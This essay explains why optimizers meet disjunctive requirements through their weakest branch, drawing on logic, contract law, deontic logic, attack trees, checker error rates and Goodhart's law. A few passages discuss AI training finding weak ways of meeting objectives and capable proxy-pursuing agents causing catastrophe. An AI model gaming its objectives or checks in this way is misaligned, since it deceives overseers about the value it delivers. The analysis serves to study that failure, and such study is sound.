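# Disjunctive requirements and why optimizers satisfy them through the weakest branch

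## Requirements that can be met in more than one way

A disjunctive requirement is met when at least one of several conditions, called branches, holds. An applicant may show a passport or a driving licence; a manufacturer may follow a published standard or prove that another method is equivalent to it; a student may pass an examination by collecting enough points from any mix of questions. People who write rules offer branches mostly because no one condition suits every case. But whoever must meet the requirement usually picks the branch, and may pick the one that does least for the rule's purpose. The requirement then secures no more than its least demanding branch. Disjunctive requirements appear in software specifications, the training of AI models, safety engineering and regulation.

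### The parts of a requirement

A software team might have a rule that a code change may be released if it passes the full test suite (a set of automatic checks on the program's behaviour) or if an engineer signs it off. The written rule is the specification. The programmer who wants the change released is the optimizer, a term that covers any person, institution, search procedure or training process that must meet a requirement and selects how. The checker is whoever or whatever decides whether the optimizer has met the requirement. In this example, the checker is the release system, which accepts either a clean test report or a signature.

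Each branch takes the optimizer some amount of time, money or effort to satisfy, and each has a delivered value, which is how much of the rule's purpose it secures. The purpose here is that customers receive working software. Suppose the test suite takes three hours and stops 90 of every 100 faulty changes, while getting a signature takes ten minutes and stops 40. Sign-off is then both the easiest branch to satisfy and the weakest branch, meaning the one with the least delivered value. The easiest branch isn't always the weakest, though. If a tangled change needed a week of explanation before any engineer would sign, passing the tests would be easier.

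The minimum value that a requirement guarantees doesn't depend on how much effort it takes to meet. Let v(A) be the lowest value, on some scale, among the outcomes that satisfy A, and define v(B) in the same way. The outcomes that satisfy "A or B" are those of A together with those of B, so the lowest value among them is the smaller of v(A) and v(B). The outcomes that satisfy "A and B" lie in both sets, so their lowest value is at least the larger of the two. This holds for any optimizer, but whether a particular optimizer ends up at the minimum does depend on the effort involved.

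The specification is also distinct from what people want. Chopra (2012), in *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation*, follows the software researchers Zave and Jackson in defining a requirement R as a condition the customer wants to observe in the world and a specification S as a description of a machine. The engineer's task is to find an S that yields R given some assumptions K about the surroundings, written K, S ⊢ R. If S describes a release procedure instead of a machine, the assumptions differ between branches. The test branch assumes that the tests exercise the features customers use, and the signature branch assumes that engineers read what they sign. Since a change may come through either branch, the team needs both assumptions to be true, even though each change has to meet only one of the two conditions.

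Chopra also describes the optimizer's freedom in contractual terms. If a customer tells an engineer that at least one of r0 and r1 must be met, the engineer can build for r0, r1, or both, and the customer cannot complain of a breach whichever the engineer picks. Preferences that the customer left out of the requirement do not bind the engineer. If r0 is mandatory and r1 optional, the customer would plainly like to have both, but the engineer can legitimately build only r0 because the customer marked r1 as optional.

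### Where the "or" stands

In classical logic, "A or B" is true when at least one of the two is true, including when both are, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on disjunction. The practical effect of "or" depends on where it appears in the rule.

| Wording | Same as | What the optimizer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed if A or B | Allowed if A; also allowed if B | Bring about one, at its own choice |
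| Forbidden if A or B | Allowed only if neither A nor B | Avoid both |
| Forbidden if A and B together | Allowed only if A is absent or B is absent | Drop one, at its own choice |

Suppose the team adds that nobody may release a change that touches the payment code or arrives on a Friday. The programmer has no choice here despite the "or", because either fact alone blocks the release. If the rule instead forbids changing the payment code and the customer database in the same release, the programmer can choose to postpone whichever change is less trouble to postpone, even though the rule contains no "or". De Morgan's laws explain both cases. Moving a negation inside brackets swaps "and" and "or", so "not (A or B)" is equivalent to "not A and not B", and "not (A and B)" is equivalent to "not A or not B".

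The first row of the table shows that a disjunctive requirement need not contain the word "or" or even sit in one place. If page 3 of a manual allows the release of changes that pass the tests, and page 9 allows the release of changes that an engineer approves, the two permissions together amount to the original rule. Each added permission creates another way to meet the requirement, whereas each added "only if" creates another condition that must be met. If page 3 said "only if the tests pass" and page 9 said "only if an engineer approves", a change would need both.

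### Who holds the choice

Logicians use a two-player game to specify who chooses between the parts of a statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* traces the idea to Leon Henkin, who used such a game in the late 1950s to explain "for every" and "there is", and to Jaakko Hintikka, who soon afterwards extended it to "and" and "or". One player, by custom Eloise, starts by defending the statement, and the other, Abelard, attacks it. The defender picks which part of "A or B" the game continues with, and the attacker picks for "A and B". If the statement is "not A", the players swap roles and continue with A. The game ends at a statement with no parts left to choose from, and whoever is then defending wins if that statement is true. The original statement is true exactly when Eloise has a winning strategy, a way of playing that wins whatever Abelard does.

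Suppose the programmer defends the claim "this change meets the release rule", with a sceptical colleague as the opponent. At the "or", the programmer picks sign-off, and the rules then let the colleague question only the signature, not the tests. For "the change does not touch the payment code or arrive on a Friday", the negation swaps the roles, so the colleague picks which of the two facts to check.

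Hintikka treated "or" as a small case of "there is" and "and" as a small case of "for every". In the example, "an engineer signs it off" means that some engineer signs, so the defender also picks the engineer. With twelve engineers on the staff, the rule has thirteen branches, and a signature guarantees no more than the most lenient engineer's signature would. "Passes the full test suite" means that every test passes, so the sceptic picks the test and will pick the hardest one.

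The logician Gabriel Sandu states the same rules for formulas in negation normal form, where "not" appears only in front of simple statements. De Morgan's laws can convert any combination of "and", "or" and "not" into that form. A reader can therefore find the choices a policy leaves to the optimizer by moving every negation inward as far as possible and looking for each "or" that remains.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that winning and losing are the only outcomes in games of this kind. The theory therefore identifies who chooses the branch, but doesn't predict which one the programmer will choose if either would win. It also treats the facts as fixed before play begins, whereas a real programmer can create the winning fact by going to a friendly colleague.

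Contract law also has to settle who chooses how a requirement is met. An alternative obligation is a duty to do one of several things, such as delivering either wheat or barley. *Article 1307-1 of the French Civil Code* gives the choice to the debtor, the party who owes the performance. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the debtor also chooses under the Swiss rule in droit-bilingue.ch's *The Code of Obligations* (1911), the Californian rule in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, and the Louisiana rule in the Louisiana State Legislature's *Choice belongs to the obligor* (1984). The Louisiana rule adds that a contract may give the choice to the creditor expressly or by implication.

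These are defaults, and the choice can pass to the other party. In California, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1449*, this happens when the party entitled to choose does not announce a selection in time. In France, if the debtor delays choosing, the creditor may, after formal notice, make the choice or end the contract. German law presumes in cases of doubt that the debtor chooses, but it lets the buyer of defective goods choose the form of the remedy. According to a University of Trier text on German sales law, a drawback of giving buyers this choice is that obstacles to a given remedy usually arise on the seller's side, so buyers are less able to foresee them. Giving the choice to the party whom the requirement protects may therefore leave it with someone less informed.

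The French article also makes the choice final: once the debtor has chosen, the obligation is no longer alternative. This matters for the release rule. If a programmer whose change fails the tests can then ask for a signature, a faulty change escapes by getting past either the tests or the engineer. If the tests stop 90 faulty changes in 100 and the engineers stop 40, the two together stop between 30 and 40, depending on how much their catches overlap. The combined rule is no stricter than sign-off alone and may well be laxer, even though the tests are good. Chopra insists on finality for software too. On this view, a system that engineers built to satisfy one alternative gets no credit at run time for falling back on the other.

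Having a choice can also work against the debtor. Under the Louisiana State Legislature's *Impossibility or unlawfulness of one item of performance* (1984), a debtor who holds the choice and finds one alternative impossible must perform one of those that remain, even if it is expensive. The creditor therefore keeps a claim when one alternative becomes impossible, which is an advantage of disjunctive requirements over single ones.

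In common-law courts, the choice also affects damages. When a defendant could have performed a contract in several ways and performed in none of them, courts in England, Canada and New Zealand measure the loss by the way least burdensome to the defendant. McLauchlan (2022), in *An Unsound Rule for the Assessment of Contract Damages*, quotes Lord Justice Scrutton's illustration from 1933. If a seller promises 800 to 1,200 tons of a commodity and delivers nothing, the buyer recovers damages for 800 tons, regardless of the average or likely quantity.

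The sums at stake can be large. In *Hamilton v. Open Window Bakery Ltd. et al* (2003), decided by the Supreme Court of Canada, Jane Hamilton had a 36-month contract that the bakery could end on three months' notice after the first 18 months. The bakery ended it early and without notice. The trial judge considered what would probably have happened otherwise, deducted 25% for the risk that the bakery would have used its right to terminate, and awarded $38,812.50. An appeal court cut this to $14,250, the figure for 18 months plus the notice period, and the Supreme Court upheld the cut. The Court reasoned that Hamilton had agreed from the start that the bakery could shorten the contract at its discretion.

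Two legal scholars think the rule is wrong. Pearce (2016), in *Of Ceilings and Flaws*, gives the example of a seller who promises 100 tons of coal, 5% more or less, and delivers none. Delivering 95 tons would have fulfilled the contract, but Pearce argues that this does not necessarily mean the buyer lost only 95 tons. The buyer had a conditional right to each quantity, and the relevant quantity is the one the seller would in fact have chosen. McLauchlan reaches the same conclusion from the principle that damages should put the victim in the position that performance would have. Australian courts have also wavered on the rule, and a New South Wales court refused to assume a choice that the facts contradict.

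The critics are persuasive about compensation, but their argument does not undermine the basic point about disjunctive requirements. Both sides accept that a seller who delivers 95 tons has kept the promise. They disagree about whether a court should work from the guarantee, which is what the buyer could have insisted on, or the prediction, which is what the seller would have done. McLauchlan concedes that sellers who face liability will ordinarily deliver the minimum, but also gives a case where the least burdensome branch is not the weakest. If 1,200 tons are already at sea and storing the surplus would be expensive, the seller's least burdensome course is to deliver all of it.

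### "Or" after "must" and after "may"

Putting "or" inside a duty also causes a problem in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Its standard system includes a principle of inheritance, under which anything that follows logically from an obligation is also obligatory. In 1941 Alf Ross found an awkward consequence of this principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* explains. Suppose you ought to post a letter. "You post the letter" logically entails "you post the letter or burn it", since an "or" statement is true whenever one side is. By inheritance, you ought to post the letter or burn it, and you can fulfil that duty by burning the letter.

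Some logicians defend the inference and say it only sounds odd because of how we interpret speakers. Nobody who knows that the letter must be posted would say only that it must be posted or burned, so hearing this misleads us into thinking that burning it is allowed. Others reject inheritance. Kit Fine's approach, which the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry summarizes, interprets a command such as "Sing or dance!" through the actions that exactly comply with it and those that exactly contravene it. On that approach, burning the letter complies with "post it or burn it" but not with "post it", a difference that matters to someone looking for an easy way to obey.

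Ross's paradox shows that a sentence that follows from a duty may be a poor substitute for it. The defence of the inference is little help to someone writing requirements, because it relies on the original duty remaining in force, so that someone who burns the letter has still failed to post it. A checker who sees only the derived sentence has lost that protection. For example, "the change must pass the tests" entails "the change must pass the tests or have a signature". A clerk who copies only the second sentence into the release manual has removed the testing requirement without making a logical error.

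Permission works differently. Georg Henrik von Wright remarked that someone who tells you "you may work or relax" normally gives you permission to work and also to relax. Governatori and Rotolo examine this principle, known as free choice permission, in *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* (2019). If P means "it is permitted that", the principle is that P(p or q) implies both P(p) and P(q). People ordinarily read a release rule this way, so a programmer told "You may release on tests or sign-off" will take sign-off to be enough.

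If the free choice principle is added to the standard logic without restriction, any permission implies every other permission. Since p entails "p or q", inheritance for permissions takes us from P(p) to P(p or q). Free choice then gives P(q), where q can be anything. Permission to order soup would therefore imply permission to leave without paying. A similar problem arises in the letter example. The duty to post the letter implies a duty to post or burn it. The standard system permits whatever it requires, so it also permits posting or burning the letter, and free choice then gives permission to burn it.

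Governatori and Rotolo respond by giving up inheritance for permissions and by restricting free choice. In one of their examples, a dinner guest may eat or talk, but not talk while eating. In another, a customer whose purchase doesn't fit may exchange it or take a refund, and taking one option rules out the other. Under full free choice, once the customer took the first option, the second would be both permitted and forbidden. In their version, a permission to do p or q permits each option separately only if no other rule forbids that option. If p is forbidden, the permission to do q remains.

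So a person who writes "may A or B" has approved each option on its own and must accept either, even if they expected people to mostly choose A. If B is acceptable only in some circumstances, the writer has to add a separate prohibition for the others, as in the shop's policy.

### Disjunctions without the word

A vague word can give a requirement several unstated branches, one for each admissible reading. Chopra gives the example of a requirement that goods "will be ordered quickly". An engineer may read "quickly" as "within two days" and build accordingly without consulting the customer, even though this is the customer's business decision.

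Pass marks hide more branches, and hide them better. Suppose the team replaces its rule with four criteria: the tests pass (T), a reviewer approves (R), the documentation is complete (D) and the code follows the house style (S). A change needs any three. Written out, the requirement is:

(T and R and D) or (T and R and S) or (T and D and S) or (R and D and S)

Requiring three of the four criteria is an "or" over four triples, and the programmer picks which criterion to drop. The last triple contains no tests. The same requirement can also be written as six conditions that must all hold, one for each pair of criteria, with at least one criterion in the pair met. This form shows that no two criteria can fail together, though any single one can.

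The number of branches grows quickly. A rule of "any k of n" can be met with exactly k criteria in n!/(k!(n−k)!) ways, which is 45 for eight criteria out of ten and 120 for seven. Chopra discusses a requirement that a company order goods within two days in 60% of instances each month. In a month with ten requests, there are 210 ways to handle exactly six on time, and the company can let the same four customers wait every time. Without the words "each month", Chopra points out, nobody can tell whether the company has met or violated the requirement, because the percentage has no defined set of cases.

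Weighting the criteria changes the branches of a disjunctive requirement but does not remove the disjunction. A rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for judging an answer, needs an aggregation rule to turn the verdicts on separate criteria into one score or decision. If tests are worth 4 points, review 3, documentation 2 and style 1, and the pass mark is 6 out of 10, there are three minimal ways to pass: tests with review, tests with documentation, and review with documentation and style. The tests are optional even though they carry the most weight, because the other three criteria add up to 6. Raising the pass mark to 7 makes the tests compulsory. A criterion is compulsory only when the other weights add up to less than the pass mark. A compulsory criterion is a common floor, a minimum condition that holds whichever branch the optimizer chooses.

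## Why an optimizer tends to take the weakest alternative

The least that a disjunctive requirement guarantees depends only on its branches. What an optimizer will actually deliver is a matter of behaviour, and the prediction that it will deliver the least rests on four premises:

1. The optimizer chooses the branch.
2. The optimizer wants the cheapest pass and values nothing beyond passing.
3. The branches differ in how much of the requirement's purpose they secure.
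4. The cheapest branch secures the least.

When all four premises are true, the optimizer takes the weakest branch, and the better branches make no difference. Each premise is false in some real cases, and the consequences depend on which one is false. If the branches are equally good, the optimizer's choice is harmless and saves money. If some optimizers have a conscience, they may do more than the minimum, but the others won't.

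### Cost and value

Let c_i be the effort the optimizer needs to satisfy the requirement through branch i, and let v_i be the value that branch i produces. An optimizer that can choose any branch, and whose only goal is to satisfy the requirement, takes the branch with the lowest c_i, regardless of v_i.

Suppose branch A takes 10 units of resources and gives the people the rule is meant to help 8 units of benefit, while branch B takes 3 and gives them 2. If the requirement changes from A alone to "A or B", the optimizer switches to B, which saves it 7 units of resources and reduces their benefit from 8 to 2.

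Adding a branch never raises the cost of compliance, because the optimizer can still choose any of the existing branches. Strengthening an unused branch changes nothing. If a regulator tightens A until it costs 15 and delivers 12, the rule looks stricter, but the optimizer keeps paying 3 for B. Tightening B does have an effect, but only until B costs more than 10, at which point the optimizer switches to A. Tightening B can also reduce the delivered value. Suppose there is also a branch D that costs 5 and delivers 1, and the regulator tightens B so that it costs 6 and delivers 4. The optimizer moves from B to D, and the delivered value falls from 2 to 1.

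Adding a branch C that takes 2 units of effort and delivers 8 units of value makes the optimizer switch from B to C. Its effort falls from 3 to 2, while the delivered value rises from 2 to 8. B saves effort by leaving out work on which the value depends, whereas C does A's job efficiently, with a fifth of A's effort. In the software team's release rule, an engineer's signature resembles B, and a faster machine that runs the same test suite in five minutes would resemble C. The team can't tell the two apart from a record of passes, so it has to measure value separately, for instance by counting the faulty changes that reach customers through each branch.

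C is a counterexample to the premise that the easiest branch secures the least, but there is a general reason to expect something close to it. A branch is dominated if another branch is at least as easy to satisfy and at least as valuable, and strictly better on one of the two. If the dominated branches are removed and the rest are ordered from easiest to hardest, each must deliver more value than the one before it, since otherwise it would be dominated. The easiest remaining branch is therefore always the weakest of those that remain. With only A and B, neither dominates the other, and the optimizer takes the weaker one. C dominates both, so once it is available it is the only branch left, and taking the easiest branch does no harm.

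The guarantee stays at 2 even after C arrives, because B is still acceptable. If the supplier of C went out of business, the optimizer would return to B.

A weak branch isn't necessarily a bad one. Suppose cost and value are measured in the same unit, and A costs the optimizer 10 and gives the beneficiaries 8, while B costs 3 and gives them 2. If these are the only branches, removing B would give the beneficiaries 6 more and cost the optimizer 7 more. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much more the rule's author cares about the beneficiaries than about the optimizer's expenses.

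### Attack trees and chains

Computer-security analysts do similar arithmetic from the defender's side. In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) puts an attacker's goal at the root of a tree and the ways of reaching it below. An "or" node costs the attacker as much as its cheapest child, and an "and" node costs the sum of its children. Opening a safe is an "or" node, because thieves can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that they can open it later. Eavesdropping on the combination is an "and" node, because the owner has to say it and the thief has to be listening.

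In Schneier's example of a safe, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. Paying that person better might raise the price of a bribe to $80,000, but the cost of opening the safe would rise only to $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs to make threats. Schneier's other example is PGP, a program for encrypting e-mail. Users worried about whether their keys should be 1,024 or 2,048 bits long, but an attacker could install software that records the keyboard, which is far easier than breaking either key and no harder when the key is longer.

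Every successful attack in such a tree causes the same loss, an open safe, so the defender can compare attacks by cost alone and wants them all to be expensive. The branches of a requirement, however, deliver different values, and whoever wrote the requirement may welcome a low-cost branch like C. Schneier's point that costs depend on the attacker still applies to requirements. Organized criminals will risk jail, whereas bored graduate students usually won't offer bribes. Likewise, c_i depends on the optimizer as well as the branch, so two firms under the same rule may take different branches.

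A disjunctive requirement differs from the proverbial chain with a weak link because a chain needs all its links, while the requirement needs only one of its branches. A load pulls on every link at once, but an optimizer can choose which branch to satisfy. Removing the weakest branch makes the requirement stronger, whereas removing the weakest link breaks the chain. The safe combines both ideas, since the owner needs every way in to fail and the thief needs only one to work.

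### Choice, conscience and ignorance

The optimizer cannot choose between branches if a contract gives that choice to a customer or creditor, or if only one branch is available in practice. For example, a two-person firm whose only engineer wrote the change has nobody to sign it off. The choice also depends on whose effort the chooser counts. Sign-off takes an engineer's time as well as the programmer's, but a programmer who decides alone may count only their own ten minutes.

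People don't fit the premise that an optimizer wants only to pass with the least effort. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined data from 90 experiments with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. In each experiment, participants privately saw a random outcome, such as the roll of a die, and received money according to what they reported. The researchers could not tell whether any one person was lying, so participants could earn the most by reporting the highest-paying outcome whatever they saw. On average, they gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. In a typical experiment with a top payment of $1, they took home 62 cents. The pattern held across a 500-fold increase in the payoff and up to 50 repetitions.

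Abeler and colleagues then ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out why. Participants over-reported less when a computer recorded the true draw. More of them lied when high draws were more common, which made a high report look less suspicious. Raising the share of high draws from 10% to 60% increased the share of liars by almost 30 percentage points. Only two of the explanations the researchers tested fit the results, and both combine a wish to be honest with a wish to seem honest.

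These results apply most directly to branches that an optimizer can pass only by deceiving the checker. A programmer who forges a signature is lying, but one who asks for a signature instead of running the tests is doing what the rule allows. Conscience probably does much less to prevent the second. Reputation can do more if outsiders can see which branch the optimizer took. For example, a company that advertises its testing would lose some of its reputation if customers saw it switch to signatures.

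If a clear conscience and a good name are counted as benefits and subtracted from c_i, the optimizer takes the lowest c_i by definition. But unless someone can estimate those benefits beforehand, the model then predicts nothing, because whatever the optimizer chooses counts as the lowest-cost option. It is more useful to keep c_i as an ordinary cost and treat optimizers as a mixed group. If three-quarters of them take A and a quarter take B, the average delivered value is 6.5. The guarantee is still 2, and the average may fall over time if those who take A at a cost of 10 have to compete with those who take B at a cost of 3.

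Optimizers also miss better options through ignorance. Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2017), in *Choose to Lose*, studied 23,894 employees of an American company who chose health insurance from a large menu. The plans differed only in their premiums and in how much of the medical costs the employee paid. For nearly every plan with a lower deductible (the amount a patient pays before the insurer starts paying), an otherwise identical plan with a high deductible was financially better. Most employees still chose a plan that left them worse off. Their own money was at stake and honesty was not at issue, so the result is hard to reconcile with any theory that people reliably find the cheapest option.

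Large companies have missed cheap options too. The US Acid Rain Program, which began in 1995, let power plants meet a limit on sulphur dioxide by burning cleaner coal, fitting scrubbers that remove the gas from their exhaust, or buying allowances from other plants. According to earlier research reviewed in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits* (Chan, Chupp and colleagues, 2017), compliance in 1995 and 1996 cost slightly more than it would have under a uniform standard. The rule that an added branch never raises costs assumes that the optimizer knows its costs and acts on them. One study in the review found that uncertainty about regulation had led utilities to rely on switching fuels instead of using the allowance market.

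This had changed by 2002. Chan and colleagues estimate that the programme cost about $200 million less that year (in 1995 dollars), across 761 coal-fired generating units, than a uniform standard with the same total emissions would have. The programme had also grown by then, so experience may not explain the whole difference. Still, ignorance and habit seem to be weak protection against a lax branch, because an optimizer with enough time, or enough money at stake, can learn.

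A process that trains an AI model may also fail to find the easiest way to meet a requirement. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) criticizes the common assumption that a trained model satisfies the objective it was trained on. The paper divides the shortfall into three errors, which come from the limited range of functions the model can represent, the limited training data and an imperfect search. None of these errors can be negative and in practice all are positive, so the existence of an easy way to meet the requirement doesn't prove that training will find it. The way that training does find may still be a weak one. For example, the paper mentions image models that learned to associate foliage with insects, and so may fail when an insect appears against an unusual background. How reward selects among such alternatives is a separate question from whether training reaches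 the best possible score.

### When choice is worth having

If the branches are equally good, letting each optimizer choose the cheaper one lowers the total cost. Suppose branch A costs one firm 10 and branch B costs it 4, while the costs are reversed for a second firm. A regulator who imposes either branch on both firms makes them spend 14 in total. If each firm chooses, they spend 8 and deliver just as much. The regulator does not need to know which branch is cheaper for which firm.

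Allowing the choice saves 6 compared with imposing A, all of it because the first firm switches to B. If B's benefit were worth 6 less than A's, in the same unit as cost, the saving would only offset the loss. The economic case for choice therefore depends on how close the branches are in benefit, which depends on the purpose of the rule.

The Acid Rain Program counted a ton of sulphur dioxide as a ton wherever a plant emitted it. Lawmakers wanted to reduce acid rain, and later research found that cutting emissions also had large health benefits. The harm to health depends heavily on where the emissions occur, and trading moved them from plants in thinly populated areas west of the Mississippi to plants in the Midwest and East, where more people breathed the pollution. Chan and colleagues compared actual emissions in 2002 with a scenario in which each plant emitted only what its own allowances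 permitted, including any saved from earlier years. Health damage was $2.1 billion higher with trading, or 1.8% of the total.

Chan and colleagues warn that this figure should not be set against the $200 million saving, because it covers every plant in the programme and the saving covers only 761 units. For those 761 units, damage was slightly lower than under a uniform standard. The comparison does show that two ways of complying can be equal on the measure written into a rule but differ on one that people later come to care about. It does not show that allowing a choice was a mistake.

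A firm's choice can also reveal private information about its costs. In the two-firm example, a regulator who sees the first firm take B learns that B is cheaper for that firm, though not by how much. Krysiak and Oberauner (2008), in *Environmental Policy à la Carte*, use this fact to design a pollution policy. Each firm chooses between paying a tax on its emissions and joining a market in emission permits. The regulator does not know the firms' technologies, and nobody knows how future shocks, such as changes in fuel prices, will affect the cost of cutting pollution.

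A firm's cost of cutting emissions by an amount a is (α + θ)a + a²/(2β), where α is a known constant, θ is the random shock and β describes the technology. When β is high, the cost of each further cut rises slowly, so a firm paying a fixed tax would respond to a shock with a large change in emissions. Society is better off if high-β firms join the permit market, where the number of permits limits total emissions, and low-β firms pay the tax. The regulator can set the terms so that each firm makes the right choice between the two by considering only its own expected cost.

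If the regulator gives permits away but taxes every unit of emissions, firms will join the permit market for the free permits, whatever their technology, so the regulator has to auction some of the permits or exempt some emissions from the tax. Firms must also commit to an option for several periods before they learn their costs. If they could wait, their choices would reflect the shock as well as the technology and would no longer reveal β. Krysiak and Oberauner took the idea from Swiss climate policy, which refunded the carbon tax to firms that committed to a prescribed emissions cut and gave them tradable permits for their remaining emissions.

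The firms in this scheme are as self-interested as the optimizer that chose B over A, but the regulator has set prices so that each firm's cheapest option is also the best one for society. Doing the same for other requirements means knowing what each branch achieves, which is often the hard part.

### Checks that make mistakes

So far, passing a branch has meant meeting its condition, but real checkers make errors. Those errors combine differently when a requirement accepts any one of several approvals than when it demands all of them. Suppose three checkers each wrongly pass 5% of bad work and wrongly reject 10% of good work, and that their errors are independent. If one approval is enough, bad work fails only when all three checkers reject it. That happens with probability 0.95³, or 85.7%, so 14.3% of bad work gets through. If all three approvals are required, only 0.05³ of bad work gets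 through, or about 0.01%, but 1 − 0.9³ of good work is rejected, or 27.1%.

| Approvals needed | Bad work passed | Good work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The only checker's | 5% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 14.3% | 0.1% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.01% | 27.1% |

Sah and Stiglitz (1985) used this kind of calculation in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* to compare ways of organizing decisions. In what they call a polyarchy, either of two managers can accept a project, while in a hierarchy both must accept it. If a single manager accepts a project with probability p, the polyarchy accepts it with probability p(2 − p) and the hierarchy with probability p². The polyarchy therefore accepts more bad projects, and the hierarchy rejects more good ones.

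To decide between them, Sah and Stiglitz consider a project that one manager approves and the other rejects. If such projects are worth accepting on average, one approval should be enough. Otherwise, both managers should have to approve. Two of the checkers in the table disagree about good work 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) and about bad work 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). If half of all submissions are good, work they disagree about is nearly twice as likely to be good as bad. Accepting it makes sense unless the harm from bad work is more than about 1.9 times the benefit from good work. One approval is probably enough when the risk is a misprint in a brochure, but both checkers should have to approve when the risk is a fault in an aircraft, which would do far more harm.

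Combining "and" with "or" can let through more good work and less bad work than a single checker does. Suppose there are two pairs of checkers, and work passes if both members of either pair approve it. With the same error rates, 96.4% of good work and 0.5% of bad work passes, compared with 90% and 5% for one checker. Sah and Stiglitz prove that adding further layers of this kind can bring the errors as close to zero as desired, so only the expense of checking prevents perfect decisions.

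All these figures assume that the checkers' errors are independent. If the three checkers in the table all miss exactly the same faults, 5% of bad work gets through whether one approval is enough or all three are necessary. If no two of them miss the same fault, 15% gets through when one approval is enough, and none does when all three are necessary.

An optimizer can do more damage than chance. Sah and Stiglitz deliberately leave incentives out of their calculation, but a programmer may know which engineer never reads the payment code. If any one approval suffices, a faulty change to that code is then certain to pass. If all three are necessary, it passes only if the other two engineers both miss the fault, which has a 0.25% chance. An optimizer without such knowledge can instead take bad work to one independent checker after another, with a better than even chance of approval by the fourteenth.

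Lenient rules may also attract worse submissions. When half the submissions are bad and any one of three approvals suffices, 12.5% of the approved work is bad. If people learn that the rule is lenient and the bad share of submissions rises to 80%, the bad share of approved work rises to 36%, even though the checkers are as careful as before.

### Goodhart's law and the multitask model

People often describe an optimizer's use of a lax branch as a case of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as one in which optimization destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They distinguish four mechanisms. In the regressional kind, selecting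 for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. In the extremal kind, selection leads to unfamiliar conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. In the causal kind, the regulator's intervention breaks the relationship, and in the adversarial kind, an agent with other goals breaks it.

A lax branch can let optimizers pass while delivering little value, without any relationship breaking down. B delivered 2 before anyone used it and still does, and the author of the rule could have known this from the start. But a Goodhart effect can still appear in the records. Suppose nine in ten optimizers used to pass by A out of habit, so a pass indicated an average delivered value of 7.4. Once everyone discovers B, a pass indicates 2. Someone relying on the old average would find that it no longer holds, which is an adversarial Goodhart effect even though neither branch has changed.

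Stronger optimization also affects a fixed list of branches differently from a numerical score. Once the optimizer has found the easiest branch, extra effort makes no difference. With a numerical score, the optimizer can always push further, and the result depends on how the score differs from the goal. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write the score M as the goal G plus a discrepancy, and calculate the expected value of G when M exceeds a higher and higher threshold m. If G and the discrepancy both follow normal distributions and G varies more, the expected value of G keeps growing. For example, it is about 0.8m when G has variance 4, the discrepancy has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The correlation between M and G shrinks to zero among very high scores, but pursuing M still serves the goal, a case Majka and El-Mhamdi call benign. In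 another case, the discrepancy takes extreme values fairly often and its largest values tend to accompany small values of G. Pursuing M then drives the expected value of G towards zero.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that when designers can convey only a modest amount of information about what they want, an agent that pursues the resulting proxy with enough capability brings about a catastrophe. With a suitable proxy, an agent whose capabilities are sufficiently limited can still improve on present performance. A disjunctive requirement behaves more like this when nobody has listed its branches, as with a vague word or a provision that accepts anything "equivalent", because a more capable optimizer will find branches that a weaker one would miss. Finding a new branch can only lower the optimizer's cost, but the delivered value may rise or fall, depending on whether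 the branch resembles B or C.

The multitask model in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains a different failure. A worker divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. If the tasks compete for the worker's attention, paying more for one takes effort away from the rest. Factory workers paid per item may make more items of lower quality, or neglect their machines. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for the tasks that compete with it, and sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to proposals to pay teachers by their pupils' test results. Critics expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear expression, which the tests did not cover.

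The worker in this model owes the employer all the tasks, but the employer cannot see some of them well, so better measurement would reduce the problem. A disjunctive requirement can fail even with perfect measurement, because a checker who knows exactly how little B delivers still has to accept it. A pass mark can cause both problems at once. Students shift their effort towards the questions that earn points most easily, and they can also drop any topic that the pass mark leaves optional.

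Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve a performance rating. Pupils could earn high scores by learning the material or by seeing the answers, and the rating did not distinguish between the two.

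## Conditional requirements met by avoiding the condition

In classical logic, "if A, then G" is false only when A is true and G is false, so it is equivalent to "not A, or G". A conditional requirement is therefore disjunctive, and an optimizer that can influence A may satisfy the "not A" branch by preventing A instead of delivering G. Meeting the requirement this way is called vacuous satisfaction.

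Suppose the software team adds a rule that two engineers must review a change if it is longer than 500 lines. A programmer with a 900-line change can find two reviewers, or can avoid the requirement by splitting the change in half. The split may be welcome if the team was worried that nobody can follow a long change. Similarly, a law that makes firms ventilate any room where they store a dangerous chemical achieves its purpose if a firm stops storing the chemical. Preventing A is a poor outcome mainly when whoever wrote the rule wanted A or assumed it would happen.

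An assume-guarantee specification has the form "if A, then G", where A describes how the system's surroundings will behave and G describes what the system will do. The specification's author intends A as a background assumption, but the system also satisfies the formula when A is false.

### A controller that blocks its surroundings

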